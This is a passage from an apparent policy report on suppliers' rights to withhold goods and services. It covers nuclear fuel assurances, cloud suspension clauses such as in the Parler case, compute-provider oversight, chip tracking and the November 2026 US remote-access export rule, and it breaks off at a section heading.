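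American law conflicted with the agreement's fuel assurances. The Hyde Act of 2006, which cleared the way for the agreement, called for limiting the reserve to "reasonable reactor operating requirements". It also called for the United States, if it stopped its own exports, to persuade other suppliers to stop theirs. The act would thus have required American diplomats to ask Russia and France to refuse India fuel, while the agreement required them to help India obtain it. Officials who answered Congress resolved the conflict by interpreting "disruption" to mean a disruption through no fault of India's, although Article 5.6 contains no such exception. On their reading, the assurances would not protect India after a nuclear test.

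Chellaney (2007), in *Text of U.S.-India Civil Nuclear Cooperation Accord Released*, criticised the agreement from the Indian side, arguing that the fuel assurance was subject to the American right to terminate and that nothing required the United States to arrange other suppliers before terminating. The agreement provides only for negotiation, so no court can settle which reading is correct. This favours the United States when it cuts off supply, since nobody could order it to keep shipping, but it also leaves India free to take corrective measures that the United States considers unlawful.

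In 2010 the United States and India added a more detailed withholding right for reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium and uranium from used fuel. *Full official text and key features of U.S.-India reprocessing agreement*, an annotated copy, gives the terms. A government may suspend its consent to reprocessing only if it determines that reprocessing seriously threatens its national security or the physical protection of the plant or its material, and that suspension is unavoidable. The decision must come from the highest level of government. The suspension lasts three months unless the suspending government extends it in writing, and after six months the parties must discuss compensation for India's losses.

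The commentary accompanying the text dismisses these limits because the United States decides for itself whether they are met and has promised only to discuss compensation. It is right that no outside tribunal could enforce any of the agreement's limits, whereas the American arrangements with Japan provide for arbitration. But it goes too far in calling the American right unfettered, since the agreement also rules out suspension for commercial advantage or over a disagreement about fuel-cycle choices. A short, renewable suspension is still easier to threaten than ending all nuclear cooperation.

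Competition from other suppliers did more than the drafting to reduce American leverage. In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the states that coordinate nuclear export rules, exempted India from some of its restrictions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*, this left decisions about nuclear trade with India almost entirely to individual governments. By June 2012 the French company AREVA had supplied uranium under a 300-tonne contract and Russia was building two reactors in India. American companies had not yet started nuclear trade with India, partly because they feared liability under Indian law, so the United States was not providing the supplies it had negotiated the right to withhold.

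### Suspension clauses at Amazon and Google

Cloud providers write their own standard terms, and most customers accept them unchanged. This gives providers a right to withhold service much more quickly. The table compares the AWS agreement of June 2026 with Google Cloud's terms from 2025. According to its change log, Google revised the suspension section only once between then and the summer of 2026, to extend it to Google Workspace, its office software.

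| | AWS | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of the acceptable use policy | Suspension immediately on notice, if AWS reasonably determines that the breach is material | Google asks for a correction and may suspend after 24 hours |
| Other grounds for immediate suspension | Security risk, possible liability, possible fraud, late payment, insolvency | Protection of the service or other customers, suspected intrusion, legal requirement, breach of listed restrictions |
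| Restoring service | No stated duty | Google lifts an immediate suspension once its cause is resolved |
| Termination for breach | After 30 days without a cure, or at once if AWS could suspend and the problem has no remedy | After 30 days without a cure; since September 2026, also at once if Google reasonably determines that the breach has no cure |

The last entry for Google comes from ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms. The change it reports brings Google's terms closer to those of AWS, which can already terminate immediately for a breach that cannot be remedied.

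Google could suspend a customer for violating its acceptable use policy without first allowing 24 hours to correct the violation. Using the service in violation of that policy also breaches the listed restrictions, and Google may suspend immediately for such a breach. A customer planning for the worst would therefore assume that it has no time to correct a violation. When Google suspends a project, it shuts down the running workloads and users lose access.

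AWS can also end the agreement for any reason on 30 days' notice, so it needs a breach only to act sooner. Customers ordinarily have 30 days to retrieve their data after the agreement ends, but AWS doesn't promise this to those it terminates for cause. Under the agreement, failing to enforce a term does not waive it, so AWS can act on a violation after overlooking earlier ones. AWS may also terminate immediately to comply with the law or with "requests of governmental entities", and a request need not be a binding order. A government could therefore obtain a cut-off that it has no power to order, if AWS is willing.

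### Parler's attempt to restore service

AWS invoked its clause in January 2021 against Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump. Parler had about 15 million accounts and removed little content until users complained. AWS told the company several times that its users' posts violated the acceptable use policy. Parler did not deny this but said it was working on the problem, according to *Court Rejects Parler's Demand That Amazon Host Its Services*, on Eric Goldman's blog. After the attack on the United States Capitol on 6 January, AWS gave Parler about a day's notice and suspended it on the night of 10 January.

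Parler sued the next day for breach of contract, antitrust violations and interference with its business. It claimed that AWS had acted out of political hostility and to favour Twitter, and asked for an order restoring service while the case continued. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington refused on 21 January in its *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction*.

While its service was down, Parler argued in its contract claim that AWS owed it 30 days to cure the breach. Judge Barbara Rothstein found that the agreement then in force also allowed AWS to suspend or terminate immediately on notice when a customer was in breach, and Parler had not denied being in breach. A supplier that includes both a cure period and a right to act immediately should therefore state in the contract which one prevails.

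Rothstein also rejected the idea that fairness or the public interest favoured "obligating AWS to host" abusive and violent content (quoted in Legal IT Insider's *Judge denies Parler’s request for reinstatement by Amazon Web Services*). NTD reports that she explicitly said she was not dismissing the lawsuit. The ruling is thus a preliminary decision by one judge in a case with extreme facts. A hospital that lost its records in a dispute over a minor breach would have a much stronger public-interest argument.

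Winning might not have helped Parler much, because it had already been offline for ten days when the judge ruled. *Parler loses early legal battle to get its Trump-friendly social network back* (Rosenblatt, 2021) reports that Parler then had only a bare-bones website that relied on a Russian-owned service. It returned in mid-February with another host. The suspension lasted long enough to do serious harm, but AWS alone could not keep Parler off the internet.

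### How buyers bargain the right away

A large customer can refuse the standard terms. In 2021 Israel's government awarded Google and Amazon a cloud contract known as Project Nimbus, worth about $1.2 billion. Citing leaked documents from Israel's finance ministry, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call reported in October 2025 that the companies may not suspend or restrict Israel's use of their services, even if Israel breaks their terms of service. A company that did so, they reported, would face financial penalties and a claim for breach of contract. Israeli officials reportedly wanted this protection in case employees, shareholders or foreign courts pressed the companies to withdraw.

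The companies have not published the contract, so this account depends on the leak. Google said that its terms of service and acceptable use policy govern Nimbus, and denied that it would evade its legal obligations. Amazon responded to a different allegation, that the companies had agreed to signal secretly to Israel when a foreign court obtained the country's data. It said that it had no process for getting around its duty to keep lawful orders confidential. Israel's finance ministry said the suggestion that it made companies break the law was baseless, and would not disclose the contract's terms.

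Google's reply does not necessarily contradict the leak. A policy can forbid a use while a separate clause bars the supplier from suspending service over it. Google could then enforce its policy only through persuasion or perhaps a claim for damages. Microsoft had no such obstacle in September 2025, when it disabled some services for an Israeli military unit after reports that the unit stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on its cloud. If the leaked terms are accurate, Google or Amazon would have breached their contract by taking the same step.

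European customers have worried more about cut-offs ordered by Washington. In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft said it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. Both statements can be true, since closing one official's account leaves the rest of the court's service running. But Khan was still cut off in practice, because of the sanctions and not because of any breach of Microsoft's terms.

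On 30 April 2025, after the sanctions but before the report about Khan's email, Microsoft promised to contest, in court if necessary, any government order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe. It said it would write this promise into its contracts with European governments and the European Commission. It also promised to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland and to arrange for European partners to continue operations if it had to stop.

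A promise to go to court can delay a cut-off, but Microsoft did not promise to disobey a final order. Like India's fuel reserve, the backup code is meant to keep the buyer running after supply stops. It would probably be less useful, since a partner would also need data centres and engineers who could maintain the software without Microsoft. The commitments also leave Microsoft free to suspend a customer that breaks its terms, a right that Google and Amazon reportedly gave up in Nimbus. The International Criminal Court chose instead to reduce its dependence on Microsoft. In October 2025 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source alternative developed in Germany.

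## Finding out whether the buyer has broken the rule

AWS could easily see what Parler's users had written because the posts were public. Most breaches are harder to detect. When a buyer resells chips, trains a model without permission or uses a cloud account to spy on people, the evidence is either out of the supplier's sight or in data the supplier has promised not to read. Companies that rent out computers can see the most, because they still run the machines their customers use.

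### What a compute provider can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes four roles for compute providers in AI regulation. A provider would secure its customers' models against theft, keep records of who uses its machines, verify what customers say about their work, and enforce rules by restricting access. Providers already suspend accounts routinely, so the main difficulty is verification, which depends on the data they hold.

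| Data | What it reveals | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, internet addresses | Who the customer claims to be | Often |
| Billing records | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Hardly at all |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Whether the customer is probably training a model or running a finished one | Yes, but the work slows down |
| Activity inside each machine | The same, in more detail | Yes, but the work slows down |
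| Code and training data | What the customer is building | Providers normally cannot inspect these |

Billing records are useful for checking rules about how much computing a customer uses. Multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the hours of use gives an upper limit on the computing the customer could have done. The records reveal almost nothing about its purpose, since the same chips and hours could produce a model that finds tumours or one that helps design a pathogen. They also don't show what data the customer used or whether it tested the model for safety. According to Heim and colleagues, a provider cannot currently check such details without reading the customer's code or data.

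Confidential computing might eventually close part of this gap. A sealed area of the chip would run an agreed check, such as a safety test, and sign the result without revealing anything else. Ansari notes that existing versions for AI chips do not work across several chips at once, while a leading training run uses thousands.

Even telling training apart from other work is uncertain. Researchers have built classifiers that recognised ten types of AI workload with 95 percent accuracy, but they tested them on standardised jobs whose owners were not trying to hide anything. If a provider had 1,000 large customers, ten of them training in secret, a classifier that was wrong 5 percent of the time would flag nine or ten of the violators and about 50 honest customers. Suspending everyone flagged would be over-compliance on a large scale, because about five in six of those suspended would be honest.

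Heim and colleagues therefore suggest that customers declare in advance what they will use the machines for, so that the provider can check the declaration against the data and ask about any differences. Declarations also help the drafter of a withholding right, because a false declaration is easier to prove than a forbidden purpose. The contract can make a false declaration a breach in itself, much as ZTE's false letters activated its denial order. The scheme works poorly when the AI developer owns the data centre, as Google does, because the company would be checking itself. Heim and colleagues consider direct inspections by the regulator and whistleblower schemes for such cases.

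### Know-your-customer checks

In a know-your-customer check, a supplier verifies who the buyer is, who owns it and who will use the supply. Banks have long had to make such checks to prevent money laundering. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the United States require them for customers renting very large amounts of computing. Egan and Heim preferred controlling rented capacity to banning chip sales because a provider can see how much a customer uses and stop the service at any time, whereas an exporter cannot take back a chip. Providers already bill by the chip-hour, so they could use those counts to issue a warning when a customer reached some fraction of a legal threshold.

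An executive order of October 2023 was meant to make providers identify foreign customers and report those training very large models. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

The checks fail most often because a supplier sees only its own customer. A shell company set up to buy for somebody else can have a genuine registration, real directors and a working bank account. A buyer that passes the checks honestly can resell the goods later. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* summarises an investigation by the non-profit C4ADS, which found Nvidia chips reaching China through shell companies, purchases for research projects and shipments via other Asian countries. C4ADS also linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American and Singaporean authorities have investigated for more than a year. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing,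 and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said his company had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" of the chips.

Counting servers can miss violations, because a buyer can show inspectors replicas. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) describes charges that American prosecutors filed in March 2026 involving another intermediary in Southeast Asia. The prosecutors allege that it bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that servers worth about $510 million went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. The accused allegedly used replica servers to fool inspectors. No court has yet ruled on the charges.

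Banks investigate high-risk customers more deeply, sometimes commissioning intelligence reports on their real owners. Heim and colleagues think compute providers could do the same, because few customers rent enough computing power to matter. A supplier could ask a little-known company where it will install $2.5 billion of servers and who is paying for them. But a check made before the sale cannot reveal a later resale, so the supplier has to check again after delivery.

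Outsiders also have trouble tracing the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI could match 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributed 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million to China. The rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

### A training run split among three providers

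A customer can also hide from honest, careful providers by dividing its work among them. Suppose the law requires a report of any training run that uses 10^26 operations, the threshold in the revoked executive order, and each chip delivers 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice. The run then takes

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds,

or about 69 million chip-hours. On 30,000 chips it lasts about 96 days. The customer can rent them all from one provider, rent 10,000 from each of three providers at the same time, or rent 30,000 from three providers in turn, carrying the half-trained model from one to the next.

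| Arrangement | What each provider sees | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| One provider | 30,000 chips for 96 days | 100% |
| Three at the same time | 10,000 chips for 96 days | 33% |
| Three in turn | 30,000 chips for 32 days | 33% |

Whether the customer uses the three providers in turn or all at once, each bills about 23 million chip-hours. A threshold applied to each provider separately therefore misses the run, even though all three kept perfect records. Heim and colleagues recommend that providers also measure the rate of computing. This would expose the customer that moves from one provider to the next, since each provider sees a cluster big enough for a reportable run, but not the customer that uses all three at once. A warning at a quarter of the threshold would catch both, but a customer that split the run among five providers would reach only 20 percent of the threshold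 at each and avoid the warning.

Providers could solve the problem by pooling their records, but they would have to do so without revealing trade secrets or breaking competition law. They can also look for heavy traffic between a customer's machines and an outside data centre, which could mean that machines elsewhere are working on the same model.

Heim and colleagues add that splitting becomes impractical for the runs that matter most. Each new generation of models tends to need about ten times as much computing as the last. If the threshold sits just above today's models, a customer training the next generation would have to split the work among more than ten providers, and few companies have enough chips. This argument is strong for a run of 10^27 operations but weak for a run just over the threshold, as in the example. Splitting is also becoming easier. Ansari reports that start-ups have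 trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on machines on different continents, connected at ordinary internet speeds. Those models are small by leading developers' standards, so the method does not yet let customers evade a threshold of 10^26.

### How TSMC and Microsoft learned of breaches

TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in 2020 to comply with American export rules. In October 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor, the Ascend 910B, and found a TSMC chiplet, a small chip that a manufacturer packages with others. TechInsights told TSMC, which matched the chiplet to an order from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC halted shipments to Sophgo and informed the American and Taiwanese governments. Sophgo denied having any business relationship with Huawei.

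Nobody has published the date of the first delivery. In April 2025 Reuters reported an estimate by Lennart Heim, of the research organisation RAND, that TSMC had made almost three million chips matching Sophgo's design in recent years. Deliveries on that scale probably continued for a year or more. The cut-off ended Sophgo's supply, but Huawei kept the chiplets it already had. TSMC went on making chips for other Chinese customers, although within weeks the Commerce Department ordered it to stop shipping them certain advanced AI chips.

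TSMC then reviewed its other customers. In January 2025 the South China Morning Post reported that the review had led TSMC to cut off PowerAIR, a Singapore company, over a possible breach of export controls. TSMC found the possible breach itself, but only after an outsider had shown it what to look for. The reports did not establish how long PowerAIR had been buying or how many chips it had received. A contract manufacturer holds the full design of everything it makes, so TSMC had better information than a cloud provider would, but the design did not show who would end up with the chips.

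Microsoft's difficulty was finding out what a customer was using its services for. In August 2025 The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, had been storing recordings of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud since 2022. Microsoft had already reviewed the Israeli military's use of its technology and said in May 2025 that it had found no evidence that the technology had been used to harm people in Gaza. It began a second review after the August report and announced on 25 September that it had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

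In its second review, Microsoft relied on its own business records, such as accounts and internal messages, and did not read the customer's data. It had known from such records for years how much storage the customer was using, but it learned what the storage was for only from journalists with inside sources. Microsoft says it disabled specific storage and AI services for one unit and continued other work for Israel, including cybersecurity. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved its data elsewhere within days of the August article, so the cut-off seven weeks later did not deprive it of the recordings.

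Suppliers should expect to hear of many breaches from engineers, reporters and unhappy employees. A withholding clause can let the supplier act on credible outside evidence and demand answers from the buyer within a few days. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* describes a bill that would pay people who report chip smuggling between 10 and 30 percent of the resulting fines. The Senate passed the bill in May 2026, but the House of Representatives still had to vote on it.

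### Checking where a chip is

A chip can help prove its location. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains the usual method. A server at a known place sends the chip a random message over the internet. The chip signs the message with a secret key that no other chip has and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. Several servers can narrow down its position.

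For example, light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,000 kilometres in total, so the chip is within 500 kilometres of the server. It could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in Shenzhen, which is more than 2,500 kilometres from Singapore. Even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit would be only 750 kilometres.

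A slow reply proves much less, because it may come from a distant chip or a congested network. If the regulator treats every slow reply as suspect, honest owners with poor connections will have to explain themselves. A determined smuggler would try to extract the smuggled chip's secret key and load it onto a chip in a permitted country, which would answer in its place. The method also needs adapting for data centres that stay off the internet for security. But it is cheap. Ansari cites an estimate of less than $1 million over several years for a network of several dozen servers.

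Nvidia already offers such software, called Fleet Intelligence. The customer installs it, and it reports the chips' location and condition to Nvidia's cloud. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), it can also confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine on the two newest generations of chips. That would make a replica server much harder to pass off. When the software was voluntary, it was of little use against smuggling because an operator with something to hide could decline it, as Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*.

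In November 2026 Nvidia began using its chip supply as leverage. It first required Southeast Asian cloud companies to use the software if they wanted to become official partners, a status that brings preferred access to its chips. On 30 November it extended the requirement to all neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. A customer that refuses the software now visibly breaks a rule, even if nobody can prove smuggling. But TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not said what happens to companies that don't comply. The software covered just over 100,000 chips, about half a percent of the 20.2 million that Epoch AI counted from all makers. An intermediary that buys servers without presenting itself as a cloud company may also fall outside the requirement.

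A chip's location does not reveal who is using it. A data centre in Malaysia can keep all its chips in place and rent them to a Chinese developer, which is why the American rule of November 2026 on remote access also puts duties on cloud companies.

### The Chip Security Act

A bill before Congress, the Chip Security Act, would make location checks a legal requirement. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that his was the last approval the sponsors needed before a vote. The act was not yet law in early December, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

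The act would direct the Commerce Department to require a tracking or inventory mechanism on advanced AI chips sent abroad. Manufacturers would also have to report credible information about diverted chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The committee's text gives the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement and lets it choose the mechanism, such as location signals, company statements or on-site inspections.

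This choice could decide whether the act works. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post by a writer who claims no legal expertise, points out that the text refers to "periodic" inspections but does not require surprise ones, so an owner could move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrive. The objection is sound, and the alleged use of replica servers strengthens it. An inspector who counts servers on an agreed date can miss a diversion that a signed location signal would reveal.

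The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. But Nvidia has decided to demand location software from foreign customers, which makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, at least for checks that rely on software.

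### Chips that need a licence to run

Engineers have proposed going further, with chips that stop working unless someone renews their digital licence, which is separate from an export licence. In the design that O'Gara and colleagues describe, the digital licence is a short file that allows one chip to do a set amount of work. The issuer signs the file with a secret key, and the chip checks the signature using a matching public key, stored in memory that the chip's owner cannot alter. The file names the chip and carries a serial number, so the owner cannot use it on another chip or use it twice. A meter in the chip counts down the allowance as the chip works. When the allowance runs out, the chip shuts down or slows drastically, to 1 percent of its normal speed in one proposal, until it receives a new licence.

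Such a chip would remove the main weakness of a right to withhold hardware, which is that chips already delivered keep working. If each licence lasted 30 days of normal use, the buyer's stock *S* in the earlier formula would be at most 30 days, however many chips it owned. The issuer could also require an audit or a location check before each renewal, so a buyer that hid something would lose the use of its chips by default.

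Parts of a meter and shut-off already exist. Intel sells licences that unlock features on some of its processors, under the name Intel On Demand. Nvidia's H100 has built-in secret keys, checks its basic software when it starts, and counts many of its operations. But engineers designed those counters for finding faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest basis for a meter because owners can reach them through the chip's software. Nobody has yet demonstrated a meter and shut-off that would withstand a government with physical access to the chip. Ansari argues that the hardware need only reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do. That would be enough for a supplier whose contract treats tampering as a breach.

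The strongest objections concern who would control the licences. A government that could switch off chips abroad would have power over every hospital, bank and army that relied on them, and Ansari expects many states to refuse such chips for that reason. Nvidia argued in August 2025 that building kill switches into chips would help hackers and hostile actors. Someone who stole the signing key could license smuggled chips, and someone who disabled the issuer's servers for long enough could stop every honest owner's chips.

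Proponents reply that several governments could share control. The effect depends on which decision they share. If five governments must all approve each renewal, any one can stop the chips by refusing, which multiplies the danger. If all five must agree to disable a chip, one government friendly to the offender can block the decision. A majority rule avoids both extremes, but according to Ansari nobody has worked out such a system in detail. On security, proponents suggest publishing the designs so outsiders can look for flaws, while O'Gara and colleagues list the new vulnerabilities as an open research question. Proponents also argue that reliable controls on the chip could spare some countries from outright export bans, giving them a reason to accept the controls.

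The political objection seems harder to answer than the technical one, because a buyer has to trust both the chip and the governments that hold the votes. Nvidia has avoided the dispute by designing its Fleet Intelligence software so that it can't disable anything. If the software shows that a chip is in a forbidden place, Nvidia can report it and refuse the customer's next order, but the chip will keep running.

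## Predicting whether the supplier will act

A supplier that cuts off a customer loses the sale, and the customer may sue. Its decision resembles the buyer's. Let *q* be the probability that somebody penalises the supplier if it continues, *F* the cost of that penalty, *G* any other gain from stopping, *L* the profit it would give up, and *C* the compensation it would owe the buyer. The supplier stops if

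*q* × *F* + *G* > *L* + *C*.

Suppose a supplier is sure that a customer is breaking a rule, and that stopping supply would cost it $500 million in lost profit and $50 million in damages. If nobody would penalise it for continuing, and it would gain nothing else by stopping, it keeps supplying. If continuing carries a 40 percent chance of a $2 billion penalty, the expected penalty is $800 million, which is more than $550 million, so the supplier stops. With a penalty of that size, it stops only if the chance of being penalised is above 27.5 percent, so a regulator that catches one offender in five would not change its decision.

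Outsiders easily overstate the profit a supplier would lose by stopping shipments. It is smaller than the lost revenue, and a chip maker with other customers waiting can sell them the same chips. The supplier may also owe the customer no compensation, because contracts commonly excuse a party from making deliveries that the law forbids. Only the part of the penalty that the supplier would avoid by stopping should count as a reason to stop. For example, a supplier that has shipped illegally for three years is liable for those years whether or not it stops today.

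The form of the penalty matters as much as its size. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main American statute on exports of commercial goods, caps civil fines at twice the value of the transaction or a fixed sum, whichever is greater. If a supplier keeps 60 cents of profit from each dollar of sales, a fine of twice the sale price deters it only when the chance of having to pay it exceeds 30 percent. A larger order doesn't change that figure, because the profit and the fine grow together. Losing the right to export is a much stronger threat, because the supplier can lose its whole business over a single illegal sale.

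### Renting the chips that China could not buy

For several years Nvidia was a supplier that faced no penalty. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy its best chips, but they could apparently rent them abroad. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), an American rule of October 2023 barred exports to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. The rule did not expressly cover chips that stayed in a foreign data centre while a Chinese company used them over the internet. BIS had also advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology.

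Data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand bought chips to meet this demand. In January 2025 the analyst Dylan Patel said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that Malaysia had been adding around three gigawatts of capacity over a few years, about as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Much of this capacity was for ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and other Chinese companies. ByteDance was also a leading customer of Oracle's and Google's clouds.

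BIS issued warnings but no clear prohibition. In May 2025 it called the training of AI models for Chinese companies a red flag for possible weapons or military-intelligence use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. An exporter that sees a red flag must ask questions, but may ship if the answers are satisfactory. A year later BIS (2026) reminded exporters that they needed licences to supply companies with Chinese parents anywhere in the world. In the same guidance, it said that genuine data centre operators could keep using the chips they had. A supplier would not give up much profit to avoid an expected penalty close to zero, and Nvidia went on supplying the region.

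### The rule of 19 November 2026

The new rule took effect on 19 November. According to BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*, it is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. It contains three requirements, which news reports have sometimes failed to distinguish. The table is based on the summaries in The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

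| Requirement | What needs a licence | Where | Main exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Advanced chips and servers for a data centre that the supplier knows will give restricted companies more than a set amount of computing | Worldwide | Computing used only for commercial recommendation systems |
| Destination | Advanced chips and servers, whatever their use | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States, if the supplier reports monthly |
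| Existing services | Continuing to provide restricted companies with that much computing | Worldwide | A period of 90 days to obtain the licence |

Restricted companies are those with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The computing limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). It applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones, so a developer can't avoid it by splitting one large job across connected sites. A sixth country, the United Arab Emirates, has its own licence requirement with an exception for preapproved companies, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

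The 90-day deadline has caused the most confusion. A Financial Times article, republished as CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, said cloud providers had 90 days to obtain a licence by proving that they had no restricted users. The law firms read the deadline as applying only to data centres that already serve such users above the limit and want to continue, which have until 17 February 2027. A Malaysian data centre with only Malaysian customers does not need this licence, although anyone sending it new servers needs a licence because of the destination. The confusion is partly due to the rule itself, which WilmerHale points out does not identify the prohibition that the 90-day licence would exempt the operator from.

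Two other provisions raise the supplier's expected penalty. BIS presumes that an exporter knows of a forbidden use if a data centre will not supply enough information about its customers, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). An exporter therefore can't protect itself by asking few questions. WilmerHale reports that, in BIS's view, exporters already needed a licence for some earlier business, for example if a restricted company was going to use more than half of a data centre's computing power. BIS says companies that broke this requirement should report themselves. A supplier that thought it faced no penalty may therefore have been accumulating liability since 2023.

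The rule also makes the data centres gatekeepers. When an operator starts renting chips it already owns to a restricted company above the limit, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs its permission. BIS can restrict future exports to an operator that misses the February deadline, which amounts to a right to withhold the next generation of chips, but it cannot switch off the chips the operator already has. An operator that plans to expand has much more to lose from such a restriction than one that has finished building.

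### Megaspeed

Nvidia had already refused one customer without a specific government order. The Commerce Department began investigating the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed in 2024 over suspected diversion of chips to China. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The next month Nvidia put the company on its internal "no-sell" list, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*.

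After another 17 months, on 23 November 2026, the government added Megaspeed and six linked companies to the Entity List, its register of foreign organisations that American suppliers may not serve without a licence. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) reports that BIS will refuse licence applications by default. Megaspeed, which says it obeys American export controls, has hired outside lawyers to conduct an internal investigation.

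Nvidia's refusal in June 2025 was voluntary in the sense that no rule named Megaspeed. But it was already illegal to sell chips while knowing that the buyer would divert them to China, and a supplier asked for its sales records learns that investigators may later ask what it knew. In the formula, *q* rose sharply in a month. Refusing may also have cost Nvidia little, because other customers wanted the same chips. The case is therefore good evidence that a supplier will act before a formal ban, but weak evidence that it will act without fear of the law.

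The later listing still had a purpose, because the Entity List covers every supplier of controlled American technology, while a no-sell list binds only the company that keeps it. The listing's exact reach is disputed. According to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*, former White House official Chris McGuire noticed that it omits a footnote that usually extends such bans to foreign-made goods containing American technology. A BIS spokesman replied that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed was now unlawful, wherever the chip was made.

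The public argument over Megaspeed shows that it can be unclear whether a supplier or a regulator is responsible for acting. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had been slow, and asked whether Nvidia had known its client and made a serious effort to prevent leaks, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Nvidia could answer that it had stopped selling to Megaspeed long before the government told other companies to stop.

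### The halt in shipments

On 26 November the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop sending servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Dell and Supermicro, which build servers around Nvidia's chips, told buyers there that Nvidia would not allow them to ship the orders. The newspaper's three sources did not know whether the halt was temporary, and Nvidia declined to comment. Four days after the report, Nvidia made its location software compulsory for specialist cloud companies outside the United States, which suggests that it wants to keep selling to those that accept closer supervision.

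Nvidia's Singapore subsidiary booked $104 billion of revenue in 2025, or about $2 billion a week. That figure overstates what the halt could cost Nvidia, because it includes some revenue from Taiwan and China, not all of it is profit, and Nvidia can probably sell many of the delayed servers elsewhere. Even losing the full $2 billion a week would not make it rational for Nvidia to ship without a licence if the likely result were criminal charges or the loss of its right to export.

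The formula passes this test, though the test was easy. Nvidia supplied the region while doing so seemed lawful and stopped within about a week of the new rule. But Nvidia had other reasons to be careful with its exports, whatever the rule required. The Commerce and Justice departments had announced that they were investigating Megaspeed for possible crimes, and Nvidia's board announced a committee on export compliance on 17 November.

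### Over-compliance

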